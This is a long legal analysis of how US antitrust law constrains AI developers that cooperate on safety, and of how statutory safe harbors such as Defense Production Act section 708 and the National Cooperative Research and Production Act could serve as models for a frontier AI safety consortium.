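# Statutory antitrust safe harbors as models for a frontier AI safety consortium

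## What antitrust law puts at risk when AI developers cooperate on safety

An antitrust safe harbor is a rule that removes or reduces a company's liability under competition law when its conduct meets stated conditions. The US Congress has written several for competitors with a good reason to work together. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) covers joint research and, since 1993, joint production. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 (SDOAA) extended the NCRPA to bodies that write technical standards. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which is older than both, gives an antitrust defense to firms that carry out agreements the federal government sponsors. These statutes now interest people outside their original fields because some of the companies that build the most capable AI models want to cooperate on safety and fear that antitrust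 law prevents it.

Developers want to cooperate on safety because one that holds back a dangerous model on its own loses customers to its rivals, and may change only who leads. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) discusses an essay in which Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such an arrangement would be an agreement among competitors about when to release products, which is close to the center of what antitrust law forbids, though other forms of cooperation are further from it.

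Take a safety consortium of four competing developers, which between them make most of the leading models. Its members do four things:

- They send one another reports of safety incidents and of vulnerabilities in their models.
- They jointly test each member's unreleased models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks.
- They write a common test standard and certify the models that pass.
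- They agree to a release hold. When a model fails the test, its developer keeps it off the market until the fault is fixed, and the other three hold back similar models.

These four examples are realistic. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists something close to each among the ways developers could collaborate. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's public models.

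### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main federal rule on agreements between competitors is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to show that the defendants made an agreement and that it unreasonably restrains trade.

Section 1 requires an agreement between separate entities, as the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986). A developer that decides on its own to shelve a model after a bad test therefore does not violate it. Even if three rivals shelve theirs a week later, the developer has not necessarily violated section 1, because the Court has never treated parallel behavior as conclusive proof of an agreement. The consortium cannot rely on this because its members have promised one another to hold back, give notice of failed tests and let others check. Felstead points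 out that the terms that would make a hold work also prove that an agreement exists.

Courts have never applied the statute's ban on restraints of trade literally, because every contract restrains the people who sign it. They use two tests, and the standard description of both is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Under the per se rule, a court condemns an agreement whose nature and necessary effect are so plainly anticompetitive that it doesn't need to study the industry first. Price fixing is the usual example. Under the rule of reason, the court looks at the particular business, the history of the restraint and the reasons for it, and then judges the effect on competition. The only question is whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition, so despite the rule's name, a defendant cannot justify the agreement on other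 grounds, however reasonable.

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, including most restrictions inside joint ventures, as the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) confirmed in *NCAA v. Alston*, a case about limits on what colleges may give their athletes. The Court also said that judges should have "considerable experience" with a type of restraint before they apply the per se rule, which condemns a restraint without examining its effects. A court may approve a venture almost at once if its members are too small to matter. The Court's example was a group of moving companies with about 6 percent of their market, whose rivals would have taken over any business they gave up. Four developers that make most of the leading models would be too large to win approval on that ground.

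### Why the release hold is the most exposed activity

A release hold resembles an output restriction, an agreement among competitors to supply less than they otherwise would. Buyers go without a product they could have had, and members no longer have to worry that a rival will launch first. The Court has long held that output restrictions are ordinarily illegal per se, and under that rule the members' motives would not be a defense.

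A judge might not apply the per se rule to a hold, and the consortium has two arguments for the rule of reason instead. The first comes from sports, where the Court has spared some restraints from the per se rule because rivals must agree on rules to have a game at all. This argument fits AI badly, since developers release models all the time without any agreement to hold them back. The better argument is that courts have little experience with holds triggered by a failed safety test, and a hold that ends when the fault is fixed does not look much like a cartel's quota. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would strengthen the case, though he still sees a considerable risk in any formal pausing agreement, such as one version of the coordinated pausing scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023.

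A hold can also resemble a group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone, especially if favored partners keep access to the model while everyone else waits. Madhavi Singh made this objection to Project Glasswing, the program through which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies access to its Claude Mythos model in 2026 to find and fix security flaws. She argued that Google could secure its browser before smaller rivals could secure theirs, and that the concerted refusal to deal with outsiders could be illegal per se. Her argument is stronger against the imagined consortium than against Glasswing, because a joint hold would bind four developers, whereas Anthropic alone was deciding who could use its own model.

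Sharing reports and testing jointly are safer because they leave each member free to decide what to sell, when and at what price. Felstead expects most such work to survive the rule of reason. But it can also reveal commercial plans. A report may mention a launch date, and a tester who spends a week with a rival's unreleased model learns a lot about the rival's next product. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead suggests that worry about regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their joint testing to public models in 2025, though this is a guess. Singh is more cautious about information sharing, noting that the Justice Department regards an exchange of information as a possible violation even when no price fixing follows. She would have the government limit such exchanges to security risks.

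Certification falls somewhere in between. Publishing a test doesn't remove any product from the market. But if large customers start to require certified models, a fifth developer will need the four members' certification to sell to them, and the members could set the test to suit themselves.

### Why safety is a weak defense

In *Professional Engineers*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the defense that a consortium sued over the hold would most naturally raise, that the restraint protects the public. A society of 69,000 engineers had a code of ethics that forbade members to quote prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would push engineers into inferior work, which would make structures needlessly expensive and endanger the public. The trial judge made no finding on whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that he did not need to,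 because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, on safety as well as on price. The Court called the society's attempt to defend itself by arguing that competition was dangerous a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repeal, because cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm, and that an industry that believes itself special should ask Congress for an exemption. A consortium that pleads only that AI is too dangerous for unrestrained competition is making the same argument as the engineers. Better evidence of the danger would not help it, because the court will not consider whether competition is harmful.

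There may be narrow ways around this. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the harms could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But a collapsing bridge also kills strangers, and the Court considered harm to the public at large when it ruled. The Court noted in a footnote that lower courts have upheld safety-related limits on marketing that had no anticompetitive effect and were secondary to the aim of protecting the public. Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist wrote separately to leave open whether professions might ever justify a restraint by benefits other than competition. A consortium's lawyers would probably do best to defend safety measures in competitive terms, for instance by arguing that certification helps buyers compare models. That argument works for a test standard but is strained when applied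 to an agreement not to sell.

### What a losing defendant faces

A violation of section 1 is a felony. The U.S. Code's *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty* sets a maximum fine of $100 million for a corporation, and a maximum penalty of a $1 million fine, ten years in prison, or both for an individual. Only the Justice Department can prosecute, and it reserves criminal charges mainly for price fixing, bid rigging and market division, so a safety consortium that acted openly would have more to fear from civil suits. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can each bring those, and a court can order the members to end their agreement.

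Private plaintiffs are the larger financial threat. Under the U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024), anyone whose business or property is harmed by a violation can recover treble damages (three times the loss), plus the costs of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. The U.S. Code also allows state attorneys general to recover treble damages on behalf of their residents, and they can sue under their own states' antitrust laws. Federal enforcement policy does not bind them, so favorable guidance from federal agencies would give a consortium only limited reassurance.

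Suppose business customers prove that a release hold cost them $100 million. The judgment is $300 million plus fees. Liability is joint and several, so the plaintiffs may collect all of it from any one of the four members, and the member that pays cannot make the other three contribute. The U.S. Supreme Court set the rule against contribution in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff* (1981). A New Orleans construction company had sued one maker of ready-mix concrete over an alleged price-fixing scheme, and that maker sought contribution from three others. The Court unanimously held that neither the antitrust statutes nor federal common law gave courts the power to create a right of contribution, and it left Congress to decide whether one would be wise.

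Under the rule, the richest member of a consortium bears the risk of every member's conduct. If a careless engineer at one company puts launch dates in an incident report, plaintiffs who can prove a conspiracy may collect all the damages from the richest member. The rule deters cartels, as its defenders say, but the U.S. Supreme Court has acknowledged that severe penalties can also deter legitimate agreements. A general counsel who believes that joint testing is lawful may therefore still advise against it.

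### Four kinds of relief

Congress can reduce the antitrust risk in four ways. It can require courts to judge the covered conduct under the rule of reason. It can "detreble" damages, which limits private plaintiffs to their actual loss plus interest and costs instead of three times their loss. It can create an affirmative defense, a ground for escaping liability that the defendant must plead and prove. Or it can exempt the conduct from the antitrust laws. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 granted such an exemption to companies that exchange data on cyber threats. In the text Felstead quotes, the exchange "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws".

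The table shows the antitrust exposure that remains for conduct the relief covers. The fixed-test and detrebling columns show that exposure if the plaintiff wins.

| What a defendant faces | Fixed rule-of-reason test | Detrebling | Affirmative defense, once proved | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal prosecution | Possible, though unlikely in practice | Remains | Gone | Gone |
| Government injunction | Remains | Remains | Gone | Gone |
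| Private damages | Three times the loss | The loss, plus interest and costs | Gone | Gone |
| Plaintiff's legal fees | Remain | Remain, unless the statute changes the fee rule | Gone | Gone |
| Joint and several liability without contribution | Remains | Remains, for a smaller sum | Gone | Gone |
| State antitrust law | Remains, unless the statute reaches it | Remains, unless the statute reaches it | Remains, unless the statute reaches it | Remains, unless the statute reaches it |

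Exemptions and defenses, which look alike in the table, work differently in a lawsuit. A member with an exemption can ask the judge to dismiss the case at the start if its conduct plainly falls within the exemption. A member with a defense may face years of document requests and testimony to show that it met every condition, and if it fails on any one of them, it is exposed to the full list of liabilities.

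The four activities need different legal protections. Courts would probably apply the rule of reason to incident sharing and joint testing anyway, so a fixed test gives them certainty more than new protection. Detrebling would reduce the damages if a court found a violation. In the $300 million example, it would cut the award to $100 million plus interest and costs. The release hold is harder to protect. A fixed test would spare it from the per se rule, but under *Professional Engineers*, safety as such does not count as a justification under the rule of reason either. Only a defense or an exemption would solve that problem.

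A law requiring developers to hold back a model would also avoid the antitrust problem, and more simply. In *Fisher*, landlords argued that a voter-approved ordinance capping rents in Berkeley, California, amounted to a price-fixing combination among themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because the city alone had imposed the caps and the landlords had only obeyed. Developers that held back a model because a statute required it would be in the same position. Some risk would remain if the developers chose the triggers for the hold, since the ruling rested on the absence of private control, and antitrust law would still apply to any side agreements. In June 2026 Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law. An exemption matters mainly when there is no such law, because developers can then coordinate a hold only by agreeing to it among themselves.

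## 1950 to 2009: Section 708 of the Defense Production Act and its antitrust defense

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the oldest of the three safe harbors, and the only one under which the government must start the cooperation. Congress passed the Act on September 8, 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began, so that the President could turn civilian industry to war production. Taxpayers for Common Sense, which monitors federal spending, notes that the Act originally contained seven sets of powers, including powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, and settle labor disputes. Section 708 was a milder power that let the President approve voluntary agreements among firms.

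Such agreements were useful because manufacturers knew things that officials did not, such as whose machines were idle and who could cast which part of a tank engine. They could divide the work sensibly only if they talked to one another, but competitors who divide up work in peacetime risk a charge of market division. The 1950 text removed that risk with an outright exemption. If the President asked firms to do something under an approved agreement and found that it contributed to the national defense, the antitrust laws did not apply to it.

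The exemption soon covered more than weapons. Small manufacturers formed production pools to take on defense work together. In 1951 the Federal Reserve sponsored a program in which banks, insurers and investment firms agreed to turn down loans that would feed inflation. That was an agreement among competitors to supply less, as a release hold would be. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, Congress barred the approval of voluntary credit agreements like this one after June 30, 1952. In 1953 it let four of the Act's seven sets of powers expire but kept section 708. In 1955 it limited the exemption to agreements about military equipment the Defense Department was buying, and it removed that restriction in 1969.

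### From exemption to defense

In December 1975 Congress replaced the exemption with an affirmative defense and added most of its current procedural requirements. Previously, the President's request and finding had been enough to exempt a firm from the antitrust laws. Once the amendments took effect in April 1976, a firm had to show that it had acted in good faith, fully complied with the section and its rules, and kept to the terms of the agreement. Congress also declared that nothing else in the Act gave anyone antitrust immunity. The amendments introduced the required finding of a threat to national defense, advance notice of meetings, and transcripts, but monitoring by the Attorney General predates them.

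Congress used the same design for oil that month, in section 252 of the Energy Policy and Conservation Act (now 42 U.S.C. 6272). After the Arab oil embargo of 1973 and 1974, the United States and other importing countries had agreed to share oil in a severe shortage, under a treaty run by the new International Energy Agency. Private companies held most of the oil and the data on where it was, so the treaty could work only if competitors exchanged supply information and redirected cargoes. Section 252 gives oil companies an antitrust defense when they do this under voluntary agreements that the government has approved, with rules on notice, records and attendance by officials much like those in section 708. It is narrower than section 708 because it covers one industry and one international program.

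The 1991 amendments to section 708 removed the requirement that firms show good faith to use the defense. Instead, a plaintiff could defeat the defense by showing that a firm had acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws. Other changes made the defense harder to claim. Congress limited it to agreements "initiated by the President" and to conduct within the scope of an approved agreement, required active government supervision, and expressly put the burden of proof on the defendant.

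In 1991, Congress also extended the section to "plans of action", which document how participants will carry out an existing agreement. Firms can therefore sign a general agreement before a crisis and add a detailed plan when one arrives, although each plan needs its own approval.

The most important change in 2009 broadened the purposes an agreement may serve. Until then, an agreement had to help defend the country through preparedness programs and through expanding supply "beyond levels needed to meet essential civilian demand". That requirement suited munitions production. Since 2009 an agreement only has to "help provide for the national defense", so it does not have to expand supply, although the section's heading still refers to expanding production. The 2009 amendments also extended the term of an agreement from two years to five and created a faster procedure for damaged infrastructure.

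### Starting an agreement

The process begins when the President finds that a situation "may pose a direct threat" to national defense or to the programs that prepare for it. This standard is low because a possible threat is enough, and a threat to preparedness programs counts even if the country is in no immediate danger. Section 708 also does not require the President to publish the evidence. President Trump made such a finding in a June 2026 memorandum to the Secretary of Defense, which The Jerusalem Post covered in *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

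After the finding, the President may consult representatives of industry, finance, agriculture, labor and other interests about making an agreement. He can delegate this authority only to Senate-confirmed officials. A 2012 executive order gave it to the heads of agencies that hold other powers under the Act. An official who uses it may be called the agreement's sponsor.

At least ten days before consulting the companies, the sponsor must consult the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Attorney General, after speaking to the FTC, must also approve the sponsor's consultation with the companies. The government's antitrust enforcers therefore know about a proposed agreement before the competitors meet, and the Attorney General can stop it at that point.

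The faster procedure of 2009 relaxes this if the President personally determines that a particular agreement is necessary after an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure". The sponsor can then skip the ten-day consultation and publish the required rules and notices as soon as practicable. The wording suggests that the damage must already have happened, and the Attorney General must still approve the consultation.

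### Rules, meetings and records

The sponsor must also have rules in force that set out how firms may develop and carry out agreements. The Attorney General must approve the rules, again after consulting the FTC. The sponsor must publish proposed rules, take public comments, and publish the final rules at least 30 days before they take effect. An agency that already has such rules can move faster than one sponsoring its first agreement.

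Section 708 sets stricter rules for meetings where firms write an agreement than for meetings where they carry it out. The table compares the two.

| | Meetings to develop an agreement | Meetings to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Government presence | The sponsor chairs, and the Attorney General and FTC chairman take part; all three may send delegates | A federal employee attends; the sponsor, the Attorney General and the FTC chairman may attend too |
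| Public notice | In the Federal Register at least seven days ahead | In the Federal Register ahead of an open meeting, or within ten days of a closed one |
| Public attendance | Open, unless the sponsor finds legal grounds for closing the meeting | Open, on the same condition |
| Record | A full verbatim transcript, which goes to the Attorney General and the FTC | Minutes, transcripts and other records, which participants keep and must open to all three officials |

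The federal open-meetings law sets the grounds for closing a meeting, which include protecting classified information and trade secrets. The records are open to public inspection, with similar exceptions. If the government improperly withholds a record, the person who asked for it can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge decides the matter afresh, and the government has to justify its refusal.

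These rules may discourage firms from joining. Participants must agree in writing to let antitrust enforcers inspect and copy their records of the agreement, so companies that fear antitrust suits would be creating a detailed archive of their dealings with competitors. Those records are the best proof that a company kept to the agreement, but a plaintiff could also use them to show where it didn't.

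The participants must also be "reasonably representative" of their industry or the relevant part of it. This makes it harder for a few favored companies to use a government-sponsored agreement against everyone else, but the sponsor does not have to admit every firm that wants to join.

### The Attorney General's finding

Before an agreement can take effect, its sponsor must approve it, certify in writing that it is necessary for its defense purpose, and send a copy to Congress, which does not have to vote. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chairman, must then find in writing that the purpose could not reasonably be achieved through an agreement with "less anticompetitive effects" or without any agreement. The finding is published in the Federal Register. A plan of action needs the same approvals.

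This inquiry differs from the rule of reason, which a court applies after the fact. The Attorney General reviews the agreement beforehand and accepts that it may well harm competition, but asks whether the harm is greater than the purpose requires. The Attorney General measures the agreement against the needs of national defense, which would be no excuse under *Professional Engineers*. The Attorney General should therefore refuse to let competitors allocate orders among themselves if sharing information about capacity would be enough.

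An agreement expires after five years unless the sponsor and the Attorney General renew it. Each renewal lasts up to five years and requires them to repeat and publish the certification and the finding. An agreement that was necessary in a shortage should therefore lapse after the shortage ends, if the officials take the renewal seriously.

Between renewals, the Attorney General and the FTC chairman must monitor the agreement to check that it serves its purpose and that participants obey its terms. They are also supposed to protect and foster competition. Either the sponsor or the Attorney General can change or end an agreement in writing at any time, after consulting the other and the FTC chairman. The defense then covers only what the firms did before the change or termination, so a company that has reorganized its production around an agreement has no guarantee that its protection will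 last the full five years.

The Attorney General must also report to Congress and the President each year on how agreements affect competition, including any harm to small business. Sponsors send a separate annual report on what each agreement has contributed to national defense.

### The defense in subsection (j)

Subsection (j) provides a defense to any civil or criminal action under the antitrust laws, or under "any similar law of any State", over steps a person took to develop or carry out an agreement. The defense therefore also works against state attorneys general. The definition of antitrust laws includes the FTC's authority over unfair methods of competition.

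To succeed, the defendant has to establish several things:

- The President, directly or through a delegate, initiated the agreement.
- The defendant acted in the course of developing the agreement or a plan of action, or to carry out one that the government had approved.
- Conduct meant to carry out an agreement or plan was specified in the approved text or fell within its scope.
- The defendant complied with section 708 and the regulations under it, and acted in accordance with the agreement.
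- The President or a designee authorized the agreement and actively supervised it.

Competitors cannot negotiate a private agreement, start carrying it out, and ask for protection under Section 708 later. They can suggest that an agency sponsor an agreement, but the defense covers only what they do after the government has initiated one.

Firms have the least control over the active supervision requirement, because it depends on how officials behave. Section 708 does not define the term. Congress added it in 1991, after the U.S. Supreme Court had begun using it in cases about private companies that claimed protection under state regulation. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), the Court held that state officials must have and exercise the power to review particular anticompetitive acts and reject those that conflict with state policy. A court might well read section 708 the same way. If so, participants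 who obeyed every instruction could still lose their defense because the official supervising them attended every meeting but never questioned anything.

It is also unclear whether the defense protects companies whose agreement fails. The defense covers steps taken while developing an agreement, and the defendant doesn't have to show that those steps fell within any approved text. This suggests that companies are protected if they negotiate properly and the Attorney General then refuses the agreement. But the supervision requirement applies to the whole defense, and it is not obvious what it means to authorize and supervise an agreement that never took effect. The sensible reading is that supervision of the negotiations is enough, because otherwise few companies would risk negotiating.

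An otherwise complete defense still fails if the defendant acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws", which the plaintiff or prosecutor must prove. Showing harm to competition is not enough, since the Attorney General may have approved the agreement knowing that it would cause some harm. They need evidence of purpose, such as a message in which a manager proposes using an authorized allocation of parts to drive a smaller rival out of business.

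Suppose three industrial valve makers have an approved agreement to divide up urgent orders from the Navy. They carry it out at a supervised meeting, and afterward two of them agree on the price they will charge civilian customers. Those two have no defense for the price agreement, because it is outside the scope of the approved agreement, and they face treble damages and possibly prosecution. The third company keeps its defense for the Navy work, because the defense under subsection (j) depends on whether the person claiming it complied. That company may still have to prove in court that it took no part in the conversation about prices.

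Section 708 therefore provides less than full immunity, although the statute uses the word "immunity" when it describes what participants lose after an agreement ends. A defendant who wins with this defense has no antitrust liability, civil or criminal. But section 708 does not stop anyone from suing, and the companies have to prove their compliance after the suit begins. The defense also does not cover claims under other kinds of law, such as product liability or securities fraud.

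### Contracts and government orders

A company that joins an agreement may have to break contracts with its customers. If it diverts a car maker's steel order to a shipyard under an emergency plan, the car maker can sue for breach of contract, and an antitrust defense doesn't cover that claim. In 1991 Congress added a separate breach-of-contract defense in subsection (o), which applies in federal and state courts when the breach was "caused predominantly" by action taken during an emergency to carry out an approved agreement or plan.

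This defense is narrower than subsection (j) because it covers carrying out an agreement but not developing one, and because it applies only during an emergency, a term section 708 does not define. A company that cancels deliveries under an agreement made as a precaution might not qualify. A company that qualifies must still do whatever it can to limit the customer's losses, for example by offering a later delivery date.

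Companies that obey a government order under the Act have simpler protection. Under section 707, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act resulting from compliance with a rule, regulation or order under the Act, even if a court later finds it invalid. The companies don't have to keep a transcript, and the Attorney General doesn't have to study alternatives. Companies that cooperate voluntarily under section 708 have to prove more. This difference resembles the one the Supreme Court drew in *Fisher*, where the landlords were safe because the city had imposed the rent caps on them.

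### What counts as national defense

Everything in section 708 depends on the term "national defense", and the Act defines it broadly in section 702 (50 U.S.C. 4552). It covers programs in several fields:

- producing or building what the armed forces or the energy supply need
- space
- aid to other countries for military purposes or for their critical infrastructure
- building up stockpiles
- homeland security
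- activities directly related to any of these.

The definition also includes emergency preparedness activities under title VI of the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Title VI covers accidents and natural disasters as well as attacks. Critical infrastructure means systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", so vital that their loss or degradation would have a debilitating effect on national security, which here includes economic security and public health or safety. A power grid, a water system or a payments network could all qualify with no connection to the armed forces.

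Congress broadened the definition gradually, adding emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure protection in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. The 2009 amendments also made "national defense" the purpose of section 708 agreements, so the section now covers about as much as the definition does.

Presidents of both parties have used the Act's other powers for much more than weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used them against COVID-19. President Biden also used the Act to support clean energy technologies, and in April 2026 President Trump declared natural gas pipelines and storage essential to national defense to support their expansion. Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, objects in *The Defense Production Act* (2026)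 that administrations subsidize favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense".

His complaint is mainly about subsidies, which section 708 does not provide, but the same definition of national defense applies to both. A President who can describe gas storage as national defense could easily describe a serious threat to the banking system or the electricity supply the same way, so the definition alone is unlikely to stop many agreements. It would still exclude some purposes, such as protecting consumers from shoddy products, unless the agreement had some connection to one of the listed programs. The Attorney General's finding is a stricter limit because it requires a reason why the particular agreement is needed.

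A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), may soon expand the definition again by giving public health events more emphasis. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill.

### Whether section 708 expires

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary, and Congress has extended it at least 53 times since 1950, by Taxpayers for Common Sense's count. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), some extensions changed little except the expiry date, while others amended the substance. The temporary provisions have lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025.

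The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists sections 707 and 708 among four provisions that do not expire with the rest of the Act. Section 708 therefore stayed in force during the 2025 lapse, and the antitrust defense remained available to firms that met its conditions.

As of December 5, 2026, the temporary provisions are in force but expire in six days. Congress extended them in November 2025 to January 30, 2026, and then to September 30. A stopgap spending law extended them again to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The President signed that law on September 2, the day after the House passed it, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. H.R. 7688 would extend the provisions to September 30, 2031.

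A lapse on December 11 would not end section 708, but it could cause two legal difficulties. The first is that the section's central term, national defense, is defined in section 702, which is not among the four permanent provisions and would lapse. A court would probably keep using the definition, since Congress can hardly have meant to leave the central term of a permanent section undefined, but opponents of an agreement could argue otherwise.

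The other difficulty is a provision that Congress passed with the 1975 amendments but never made part of section 708. It bars anyone from reading the Act as granting immunity for conduct after the Act's "expiration or repeal". A plaintiff could argue that the Act has expired once most of it lapses, and that subsection (j) offers no protection until Congress revives it. The better answer is that an Act with permanent provisions has not expired while those provisions are in force. But the defendant has the burden of proof under subsection (j), and a cautious lawyer would not want to test that answer in a treble-damages suit.

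## 1984 to 1993: The research and production act and single damages

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires much less of companies than section 708 does, and protects them less. Competitors can start a venture on their own initiative, without an official at their meetings or anyone's approval of their plans. If they notify two federal agencies and later lose an antitrust suit, they pay single instead of treble damages. Courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason whether or not the companies gave notice. In 1993 Congress extended the act to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA).

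### The fear behind the 1984 act

American manufacturers were losing ground abroad when Congress took up joint research in 1983. Wright's *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* (1986) reports that the United States lost world market share in seven of ten high-technology sectors between 1965 and 1980. Members of Congress pointed to Japan, whose trade ministry could exempt joint research from the country's antimonopoly law and had organized and helped fund large projects. Supporters of a new law believed that American firms would also pool their research if they did not fear treble damages.

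President Reagan (1983), in *Statement on Proposed Legislation To Improve Industrial Productivity and Competitiveness*, argued that a court might overlook the benefits of joint research, and that triple damages made the risk of such a mistake needlessly large. Under his bill, companies that fully disclosed a venture to the Justice Department and the FTC would owe only actual damages plus interest. The House passed its version 417 to 0, and the Senate passed a similar one 97 to 0. Reagan signed the final text on October 11, 1984.

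There was little evidence that antitrust law had prevented useful research. An assistant secretary of commerce testified that no major company's lawyer would let the chief executive risk treble damages and criminal penalties by pooling research. But Justice Department officials, who supported the legislation, could not name a venture that antitrust concerns had stopped. No court had found joint research unlawful, and the department had never prosecuted anyone for it. Some law professors told Congress that the law was already permissive, and one of them, Joseph Brodley, thought executives avoided joint ventures because they are hard to manage. According to Wright, Congress essentially ignored the professors.

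The best example on the other side was the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research company in Austin, Texas, with more than twenty corporate shareholders. After it formed, a well-known plaintiffs' lawyer threatened each participant with an antitrust suit. Its founders reported that fear of liability had made many companies hesitate to join. The shareholders still invested $600 million, so the fear, though real, did not stop the research in the best-documented case.

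The government had objected to one joint research program, an agreement among the major carmakers to develop pollution controls. The Justice Department alleged that the carmakers had a reason to go slowly, since the program had no deadline and a working device would raise their costs without selling more cars. In 1969 they accepted a consent decree that barred them from conspiring to delay or obstruct the devices. The case is a warning for any safety consortium, because competitors can use joint work on a safety problem to delay solving it. The conference report on the 1984 act lists agreements to slow innovation among the harms that courts should look for.

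### Why Congress added production

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 covered theory, experiments, and the building and testing of prototypes. It excluded agreements to make or market anything except proprietary information developed through the venture, such as patents. Companies that had designed a memory chip together therefore lost the act's protection if they then built a plant together.

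By the end of the decade, many in Congress thought the law should go further. Senator Patrick Leahy complained that Americans did the inventing while "the Japanese and others do the manufacturing", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Bill Easing High-Tech Joint Ventures OKd* (1992). The newspaper's examples were video recorders, memory chips, industrial robots and liquid-crystal displays.

Some early bills went much further than the law Congress eventually passed. *Antitrust and International Competitiveness* (Stockdale, 1993) describes proposals from 1989 and 1990 for a safe harbor limited to production ventures whose members lacked market power. Other bills would have exempted a venture from all antitrust penalties and damages if the antitrust authorities reviewed and approved it. The bills in the next Congress dropped both ideas and simply extended the 1984 act.

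Stockdale opposed even that. He argued that special treatment is justified mainly because firms spend too little on research, since a firm that pays for a discovery often cannot stop others from benefiting. A joint venture helps because its members commit to sharing the cost before there are any results to copy. Stockdale expected the benefit to be greatest in basic research and in subjects of limited commercial importance, such as environmental, health and safety problems. He expected joint production to bring smaller benefits and a greater danger that a few large firms would come to control a market. His reasoning favors joint AI safety research over a shared chip plant, although the carmakers' pollution research was also the kind of work he had in mind.

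Congress argued more about where ventures would put their factories. The Senate bill of 1992 required a venture's principal manufacturing facilities to be in the United States. The first Bush administration threatened a veto, saying the rule would discriminate against ventures that manufactured abroad and might provoke similar treatment of American firms. The sponsors then agreed to accept plants in countries that gave American companies reciprocal antitrust waivers, and the bill passed 96 to 1. Howard Metzenbaum, who cast the dissenting vote, objected that it showed businesses they could "push" Congress to weaken antitrust law "under the guise of international competitiveness". The House adjourned without acting on the bill.

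An amended version of the act became law on June 10, 1993. In *Remarks on Signing the National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993*, President Clinton (1993) said that new products would increasingly require more money and skill than any single company had. He also expected the law to clear up "misapprehensions about antitrust risk".

Congress took the same view in its *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* (1993), whose findings state that antitrust law "may have been mistakenly perceived to inhibit" cooperation that helps competition. On this account, the ventures were already lawful and companies mainly needed reassurance. That helps explain why the act's relief is modest, and it limits the act's value as a precedent. Joint testing of AI models resembles the ventures Congress had in mind, because courts would probably uphold it anyway, but a release hold does not, because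 it may actually be illegal.

Single damages, however, were more than reassurance. As Wright points out, lower damages changed the law and did not merely clarify it.

### What counts as a joint venture

The amended text, U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1993), occupies sections 4301 to 4306 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. Section 4301(a) defines a joint venture as "any group of activities" by two or more persons for one or more of these purposes:

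- theoretical analysis, experiments, or systematic study of phenomena or observable facts
- developing or testing basic engineering techniques
- turning scientific or technical findings or theory into practical applications for experiment and demonstration, which includes making and testing experimental models, prototypes, equipment, materials and processes
- producing a product, process or service
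- testing in connection with the venture's own production
- collecting, exchanging and analyzing research or production information.

The members need only a contract, not a company, and the definition even includes an attempt to make a contract. They may run shared facilities, keep their work proprietary, apply for patents and license the results.

Section 4301(b) removes eight activities from the definition. The 1984 act had only three exclusions, and Congress rewrote and extended them when it amended the act to cover production.

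| Paragraph | Excluded activity | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | Exchanging information among competitors about the costs, sales, profitability, prices, marketing or distribution of any product, process or service | Information reasonably required to carry out the venture's purpose |
| (2) | Any agreement or other conduct "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving" a member's marketing, distribution or provision of any product, process or service | (A) Distributing the venture's own output among its members, in accordance with the venture; (B) marketing proprietary information, such as patents and trade secrets, developed through a venture with a written agreement from before June 10, 1993; (C) licensing, conveying or transferring intellectual property developed through a venture with a written agreement from that date or later |
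| (3) | Any agreement or other conduct to restrict or require (A) the sale, licensing or sharing of inventions, developments, products, processes or services that the venture did not develop or produce, or (B) a member's participation in other research and development | Terms reasonably required to prevent misappropriation of the venture's results or of proprietary information that a member contributed |
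| (4) | Any agreement or other conduct allocating a market with a competitor | None |
| (5) | Exchanging information among competitors about production outside the venture | Information reasonably required to carry out the venture's purpose |
| (6) | Any agreement or other conduct restricting, requiring or otherwise involving the production of a product, process or service | Production by the venture itself |
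| (7) | Using existing facilities for the venture's production | Production of a new product or technology |
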